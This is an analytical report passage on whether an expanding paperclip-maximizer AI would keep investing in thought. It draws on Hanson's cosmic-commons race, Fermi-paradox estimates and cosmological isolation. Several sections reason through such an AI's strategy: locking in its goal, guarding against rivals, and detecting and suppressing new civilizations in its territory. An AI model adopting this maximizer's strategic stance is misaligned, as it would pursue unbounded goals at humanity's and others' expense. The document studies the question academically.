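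Selection requires inheritance, so new colonies have to resemble the ones that founded them. Maximizers should meet this condition better than any animal does, because they can copy their designs almost exactly.

Competition can favor more intelligent agents only if agents that do badly lose ground to agents that do well. This can happen while space is still empty, because the fastest colonists leave the most descendants. It can also happen once space is full, because one agent can then grow only by taking territory from another.

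Selection also takes many generations to have much effect, unless the differences between variants are large. If one variant leaves 1% more descendants per generation than another, its numbers relative to the other's double in about 70 generations and grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The clearest model of selection during expansion is in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which predates the grabby model by more than twenty years. In it, colonists send out "seeds" that land at "oases", such as stars. Each seed grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumes that colonies are independent, that their values vary or can change, and that technology has stopped improving.

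If a seed flies a distance x at speed v and the new colony then waits a time s before launching, the frontier advances at

x / (s + x/v),

leaving out the time needed to stop. Suppose each flight covers 100 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 200 years. A colony that waits 50 years advances at 0.4 of light speed on average. If it spends another 50 years on philosophy, its speed falls to 0.33. The faster line of colonists would cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in 250,000 years, while the slower one would need 300,000 years and find the best oases already taken. (The numbers are invented.)

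Hanson finds that, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis at the leading edge survives to found a new colony. If two survived, the colonists could have launched earlier or flown farther, losing more seeds but still keeping their line going, and those who did would have pulled ahead.

Tough seeds are extremely valuable. Suppose a colony must launch a trillion seeds for one to survive the flight, and each seed faces a constant risk per light year. Halving that risk reduces the number of seeds needed to a million, and halving it again reduces it to a thousand. The first halving would therefore be worth up to a million times as many resources per seed.

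Better thinking helps in this race only if it has practical results, such as tougher seeds or the discovery of free oases, but Hanson's colonists have already found the best designs. Colonists will, however, wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep up with the frontier, which could include research. Hanson suggests that this might matter in a model where technology still improves.

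The colonists who fall behind try to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and moves on, leaving the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a less technical version of the argument, he writes that the race would not favor idle gods or Matrioshka brains, computers the size of a solar system. Frontier colonists would have few luxuries. Those slightly behind would put more into observing, maneuvering and fighting, because more of the oases they reached would be occupied. He estimates at least a 5% chance that these assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants well.

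### Why a maximizer might avoid the race

Hanson's race depends on many short hops. Crossing a galaxy in hops of 100 light years takes 1,000 generations, but a frontier that jumps seven million light years from one galaxy to the next crosses half a billion light years in about 70 generations (arithmetic). *Space races*, a study of how to settle the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's short hops give selection many generations while long-range colonization gives it few, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. The 2008 version of Hanson's model assumes that no seed can reliably make a fast voyage of a million light years, so the model fits expansion within one galaxy better than the spread of grabby civilizations between galaxies.

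Coordination can also prevent the race. Hanson describes a strong central government that gives every colonist nearly the same personality, with each colonist preventing changes in its neighbors, its descendants and its future self. Their shared personality could then determine the pace of expansion. A maximizer that protects its goal would closely resemble this case. Its colonies would all be maximizing the same total, so they would have no reason to waste fuel racing one another. They would still hurry wherever an outsider might arrive first.

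It is uncertain how closely the colonies would keep to their original design. In a mailing-list exchange about the 1998 paper, Hanson conceded that mutations might produce colonists who stayed behind, and said it wasn't clear how much mutation there would be. In the same exchange, Wei Dai asked in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would need to build a model to find out.

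### After space is full

Hanson's 2008 version assumes that a settled oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it. The first colonists to stay can then keep their oasis indefinitely. How they use it depends on the habits they had when they stopped racing, which Hanson calls somewhat arbitrary because the race hardly affected them. He allows that local selection might eventually favor some habits over others.

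The effect of competition depends heavily on whether conquest is worthwhile. Suppose thinkers, which put 10% of their resources into thought forever, hold half of all territories, and stoppers, which put almost nothing into thought, hold the other half. If conquest isn't worthwhile, these shares stay the same. If it is, random pairs of territories fight in each round, and the winner fills the loser's territory with copies of itself.

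When thinking still produces better weapons, suppose that thinkers beat stoppers 60% of the time. If p is the thinkers' share of the territories and w is their chance of beating a stopper, their share after the next round is

p + (2w − 1)p(1 − p).

If nothing is left to discover, thinking only uses up resources. Suppose two rivals each have 100 units, and one spends 10 on thinking and 90 on weapons while the other spends all 100 on weapons. By Tullock's contest formula with m = 1, the rival that keeps thinking wins 47% of the time.

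| Case | Territories held by thinkers after 3 rounds | After 20 rounds | Share of all resources used for thought after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest doesn't pay | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Conquest pays and thinking improves weapons | 65% | 99% | 9.9% |
| Conquest pays and nothing is left to discover | 46% | 26% | 2.6% |

If conquest takes more resources than it yields, the amount of thought in a region depends on which civilization arrived there first. An AI that has stopped thinking is safe from conquest, but so is a civilization that uses a tenth of its galaxies to write poetry. If conquest yields more than it takes, competition increases the amount of thought only while more thinking helps win wars. Once it no longer helps, competition eliminates the civilizations that keep thinking.

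Twenty rounds of conquest may be an overestimate. An army moving at half the speed of light could cross at most about twenty of the smallest territories in Hanson's grabby model, or about three of the largest, before the expansion of space put the rest out of reach (this report's arithmetic). At 2% of light speed, it couldn't cross even one of the smallest. Selection among whole civilizations would then be weak even if conquest were worthwhile.

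Successful conquest would also reduce the number of competitors. The calculation treats each captured territory as a new, independent competitor, but a maximizer's copies would probably stay united. If every winner absorbed its opponent, a thousand territories would have a single owner after about ten rounds, and that owner could stop thinking because no competitor would be left to replace it.

Both types in the table also follow the same policy forever, but a maximizer has no reason to. It could think as much as the thinkers while discoveries still helped it win wars, then stop and use the freed resources for weapons. In a long contest, it should do at least as well as either type. If selection works at all here, it seems to favor agents that treat intelligence as a means to their goals, which is nearly the opposite of what Land expects.

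## What remains if there are no rivals

Competition can reward thought only while there is somebody to compete with. But a maximizer "without rivals" could be in any of four situations:

- Nobody else exists, and nobody ever will.
- Other civilizations exist, but too far away for either side ever to reach the other.
- The maximizer sees nobody and can't tell whether anyone is there.
- Nobody is outside, but a new civilization could still evolve on a planet inside the maximizer's territory.

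Every maximizer starts out unable to tell, so a lot depends on how likely the other possibilities are.

### Whether anyone is there

Hanson's grabby model assumes that expanding civilizations exist and estimates how far away they are. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) ask how surprised we should be if there were no other civilizations. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that so many stars must have produced many civilizations and the fact that we see none. They argue that this expectation comes from ignoring how uncertain we are.

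The usual estimate multiplies the seven factors of the Drake equation: how fast stars form, how many have planets, how many of those planets are habitable, how many habitable planets develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and how long a civilization stays detectable. People normally use a single best guess for each.

A toy example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint for each, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^-44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, and do this many times, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product very small.

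For the real equation, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord first drew each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then used their own judgment of how uncertain each factor is. How often life begins is by far the most uncertain factor, because nobody knows how much suitable material a young planet contains or how large a molecule has to form by chance before evolution can take over. For this factor, they used a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on life starting once per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

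With these inputs, the average number of civilizations in the Milky Way is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The average is high because a few of the possibilities have a very large number of civilizations. The table shows how different kinds of evidence change the chance that we are alone.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
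| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No sign that anyone ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The starlight row is based on an assumed 50% chance that such civilizations are possible and an assumed 1% chance that any given civilization becomes one.

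The result depends mostly on the width of the bell curve. If the standard deviation were 20 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the chance of being alone in the observable universe, before any evidence, would be about 25% instead of 38%. If it were 5, the chance would be about 1% (arithmetic). Other changes matter much less. With the most optimistic published value for every other factor, Sandberg and colleagues still get 32%. A standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude is hard to rule out while nobody knows how life began, though it may sound absurd. A maximizer could narrow the range quickly by checking its first few million planets for microbes. If it found that life had started independently on many of them, it should become much less confident of being alone.

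These figures also count civilizations that we could detect now, but a civilization must expand to be a rival. The chance that no rival exists today is therefore somewhat higher than the table suggests, though the table leaves out civilizations that have yet to appear.

### What a failed search implies

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) examines what we should conclude if a thorough search of the sky found no expanding civilizations. It uses the self-indication assumption, which favors possible universes with more observers in our situation.

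The self-indication rule favors low values of v, the speed of expansion as a share of light speed, and of q, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. When v and q are low, expanders have left more empty space in which civilizations like ours can appear. The rule divides the original weight on each speed by v³, because the volume an expander fills grows with the cube of its speed, and divides the original weight on each value of q by q. Someone who started with equal weight on top speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 of light speed should become about 99.9% sure of 0.1.

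But slow expanders should be easy to see. If a search finds none, the weight on each speed is divided by

v³ + s(1 − v³)

instead, where s is the share of the visible expanders that the search would have found. For the person who started out undecided, this gives the following results (arithmetic):

| Share of visible expanders the search would find | Credence in the slow speed after finding none |
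|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

A perfect search gives no information about q, which changes only when a civilization begins to expand. A maximizer launching its first intergalactic probes should therefore return to its original estimate of how often others manage to do the same.

An empty sky rules out only civilizations whose light has had time to reach us, so it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Under Olson and Ord's assumptions, even if a perfect search finds nothing, the expected peak rate is one civilization starting to expand per billion years in every 1,268 cubic billion light years. At that rate, about 15 would start every billion years within the region that light leaving Earth today can still reach (calculated from their formulas).

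Without the self-indication rule, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. Olson and Ord also begin with enormous uncertainty about how common civilizations are, and nearly all the orders of magnitude that fit an empty sky are so low that we would be alone. The two papers reach different conclusions because they use different anthropic rules, the same choice that divided Cook's results about grabby civilizations. The difference hardly reflects a disagreement about astronomy, since Toby Ord is an author of both papers, and better telescopes wouldn't settle which rule to use.

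### What a lone maximizer would think about

Bostrom calls a single power with no competitors a singleton. A superintelligent singleton would still have reasons to improve its technology, since that would let it make more of whatever it wants from the same matter. Better thinking would also improve its decisions, which matters most to an agent with an unbounded goal that is about to become the first superintelligence, because it may then decide what happens to everything within reach.

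So even a maximizer certain of being alone would do a lot of thinking early on. It would also lose little by taking its time. Each year of delay puts about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of range, even for something traveling at almost the speed of light. At that rate, a million years of study before launch would lose it about 0.02% of the galaxies. Waiting could lose it far more if a rival might be racing for the same galaxies.

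But these reasons for thinking eventually stop applying. Bostrom points out that information is worthless to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

He also lists reasons for a singleton to leave a technology undeveloped. It may have no use for the technology, or developing it may take too many resources. If the singleton isn't sure it will stay stable, it may avoid inventions that would make a breakup more likely or more destructive. Weapons seem like an obvious example. A lone maximizer could use them only on its own machines, and a colony whose goal had changed would be more dangerous with them. The usual argument for building them, that somebody else will do it first, no longer applies.

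Bostrom describes an agent that might never finish. It wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then uses its spare resources to check the count over and over, because it has no better use for those resources. An agent that cares only about its home planet might also use the rest of the universe to work out better ways of running and defending that planet. A maximizer could always use the resources to make another paperclip, so it probably does less thinking in the long run than an agent with a more limited goal.

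In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thinks that a patient singleton that took care to avoid catastrophes and faced no intelligent opposition could eventually settle much of the reachable universe, even if it began with only the abilities humanity has today. If so, an agent without rivals needs superintelligence mainly to settle it sooner and waste less.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), with enough power to defend itself, could pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years, because error correction could keep digital copies of its goals from changing. AGI means AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. They count aliens among the outside threats to this stability. Much of the institution's thinking would go into applying complicated human values to new situations.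 A maximizer wouldn't need to do that, so if its goal stayed fixed and nobody else existed, it could be just as stable with far less thought.

### Insurance against an unlikely rival

A maximizer that can't tell whether it is alone faces a problem like buying insurance. Suppose the chance that a rival exists is one in a million. Suppose also that the rival would take everything from an unguarded maximizer, and that a full guard would certainly stop it. The guard is then worth up to a millionth of everything the maximizer has. If it has a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that is the resources of 100,000 stars.

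Those stars are a tiny share of the galaxy, but they could power a vast amount of thought. If they all shone like the Sun and the maximizer used a thousandth of their power for thought, it could run about 2 × 10^27 computers that each used as much power as a human brain. That is more than 10^17 for every person now alive (arithmetic). Anyone who hopes for a universe with a lot of thought in it might be satisfied with this, whatever happens in the other 99.9999% of the galaxy.

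However, a millionth is only the most that the guard could be worth, and an adequate guard may need more. By the earlier rule for when conquest is worthwhile, a defender with a 20 to 1 advantage must devote 4% of its galaxy to defense. A one in a million risk is far too small to justify that, so the maximizer would do better to take the risk. A full guard that satisfied the rule would be worthwhile only if the defender's overall advantage were at least 800,000 to 1 (arithmetic).

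A partial guard could still make sense. If a hundredth of a full guard stopped half of the possible attacks, it would be worth up to half a millionth of the maximizer's holdings. The maximizer might build only some sensors and store a design for the rest of the guard, if it expected enough warning to build the rest.

Guarding also becomes less valuable as evidence builds up that no rivals exist. Suppose each search of the surrounding universe has a 90% chance of finding a rival if one exists. If the searches fail independently, every empty result cuts the remaining risk to about a tenth of what it was. But the searches may all share a flaw, such as looking for the wrong kind of signal, which Sandberg and colleagues treat separately as systematic failure. The last column is calculated from a starting risk of one in a million and assumes a 1% chance that the maximizer's methods can't recognize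 the rival at all.

| Searches that found nothing | Most a full guard is worth, with independent failures (stars) | Most it is worth, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,900 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,990 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,001 |

If searches fail independently, further searches also soon stop being worthwhile. After four searches, the remaining danger amounts to only ten stars, so even a perfect fifth search would be a waste if it used more than ten stars' worth of resources.

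If the maximizer's searches might all share a flaw, the value of a guard against rivals never falls below about 1,000 stars unless the maximizer finds a new way to look for them. Its most useful thinking would then be about what kinds of rivals its sensors could miss, such as civilizations that expand but leave the stars looking natural. Even that thinking is worth at most a hundred-millionth of the galaxy.

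Bostrom warns that strategic considerations complicate the position of an agent unsure whether other superintelligences exist, in ways that nobody fully understands. The insurance calculation leaves these considerations out. It treats a rival like a fire, which is no more or less likely to start because the owner has a smoke detector, whereas a real rival might see a strong guard as a threat or be deterred by it. Bostrom adds that the agent might suspect it is living in another superintelligence's simulation, in which case neither searching space for that superintelligence nor having weapons would help.

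### Rivals that can never arrive

Other civilizations might exist but be too far away to matter. Light leaving today can never reach anything more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that we can see well beyond that distance because the light we receive set out when everything was closer together. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can observe are still within reach.

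*The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed this boundary. Nothing that leaves them from now on can get here. A maximizer could therefore detect a civilization in very old light and correctly ignore it. It would have to be careful, though, because ships that left billions of years ago might already be on the near side of the boundary.

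Two expanding civilizations can meet in the middle, so they can start twice as far apart as either could travel alone. If both start today and travel at almost the speed of light, they can meet if they begin less than 33 billion light years apart. At half that speed, the limit is 16.5 billion light years. If another civilization started today at a random place in the observable universe, the chance that it could ever meet us would be about 36% at the higher speed and about 4.5% at the lower one (arithmetic). Neighbors as close as those in Hanson's model are well inside both limits.

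A maximizer gains nothing by guarding against a civilization that can never arrive, but it might still think about one for an odd reason. Bostrom mentions agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. Such an agent might behave more generously in the hope that distant agents like it are doing the same. It would be trying to learn what kind of agent it resembles rather than preparing to defend itself, and it could presumably settle on a policy and then stop thinking about the question.

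#### When everyone is out of reach

Eventually every outside rival becomes unreachable. According to Ord, the expansion of space will approach a steady rate at which distances between galaxy groups double every 12 billion years. Gravity holds each group together, so our galaxy will stay with the other 54 members of its Local Group while everything else moves away. After about 150 billion years, not even light will be able to cross to the nearest neighboring group, though Ord cites other calculations of 100 and 175 billion years. This cosmological isolation will happen to all groups at roughly the same time.

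Each halving of travel speed makes the cutoff one doubling, or 12 billion years, earlier. By this arithmetic, an army moving at 2% of light speed would lose its last chance to reach a neighboring group roughly 80 billion years from now, about 68 billion years before light does. Until light could no longer make the trip either, the two sides could still exchange messages and fire lasers, but that army could no longer invade.

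On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson describes the time before isolation as a long period in which each civilization hears about, and even meets, thousands of others. A maximizer could have a lot to think about then. After isolation, nobody from another group could attack it, so this reason for vigilance would end even if many enemies still existed elsewhere.

Two rivals in the same group or cluster would be an exception, because gravity would keep them together for as long as it lasted. The largest clusters have a radius of about 10 million light years. In a territory a billion light years wide, only about 6% of the volume is that close to the border (arithmetic), so most clusters would have a single owner. Rivals might benefit from exchanging some galaxies before they became isolated, so that no cluster had two owners.

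The maximizer's territory would also break up into groups that could not contact, help or harm one another. Each group would have its own copy of the goal, and if one copy went wrong, the damage would stay within that group.

All this assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord says strong evidence supports this model, but it isn't settled and some evidence casts doubt on it. If the expansion stopped accelerating, isolation might never come, and an attack could arrive from much farther away and much later. A maximizer that gave this even a 1% chance might keep some of its sensors running past the date when it expected to become isolated.

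### New civilizations inside the territory

A new civilization could still evolve inside an isolated maximizer's own territory. Olson and Ord, like Hanson, assume that new civilizations appear only in space that nobody has filled yet, but a maximizer needs time to fill its territory.

The risk is greatest between the maximizer's arrival in a galaxy and the time it finishes converting the planets. Suppose this takes 10 million years. If one galaxy in a million produces an expanding civilization over about ten billion years, the chance of one starting in a given galaxy during those 10 million years is very roughly one in a billion. Across a territory of 30 million galaxies, the expected number of such civilizations is about 0.03. These inputs are uncertain, but even if the estimate were ten times too low, the maximizer would still expect none.

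Watching for newcomers also takes little thought. Humans needed about three million years to get from the first stone tools to spacecraft. If other species develop at a similar pace, visiting every planet once every 100,000 years would find nearly all of them while they were still making simple tools. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means visiting a million systems a year, which automated guards could do.

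A species that already had advanced technology when the maximizer arrived would be harder to deal with, because it might build its own superintelligence within centuries or hide machines before the guards reached it. The maximizer would need to think about such resistance as it expanded, but much less once it had searched and converted the whole galaxy. Any later trouble would probably come from its own machines, which aren't rivals in the sense used here.

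### Counting years and counting resources

In a book recommendation on Five Books, Ord says the stars will burn out in 100 trillion years. If isolation comes after 150 billion years, outside rivals can matter for only about 0.15% of that time. Estimates of 100 and 175 billion years give shares of 0.1% and about 0.18%. Ord also says the remains of dead stars will gradually disappear over about a trillion trillion trillion years, and outside rivals could matter for hardly any of that period.

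Measured in years, the claim that a maximizer could never stop thinking about rivals is wrong by a huge margin. But years may be the wrong measure, because a maximizer has no reason to leave stars shining for 100 trillion years if it can turn them into paperclips sooner. It might use up nearly everything while rivals could still reach it, so that almost nothing happens afterwards.

Suppose the maximizer devotes 1% of the resources it uses before isolation to vigilance, and none after that. If it uses its resources at a steady rate over 100 trillion years, vigilance takes about 0.0015% of the total. If it uses 99% of them before isolation, vigilance takes 0.99%, about 660 times as much. It thinks about rivals for the same number of years in both cases.

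How long the maximizer needs a guard also depends on its exact goal. If it wants to have made as many paperclips as possible, destroying a finished paperclip doesn't lower the count, so it needs to protect only the matter it hasn't used yet. The need for a guard then shrinks as production goes on, and might end long before isolation. If it wants as many paperclips as possible to exist for as long as possible, it has to protect the finished ones as well. But once the other galaxies are out of reach, it is mostly protecting them from decay.
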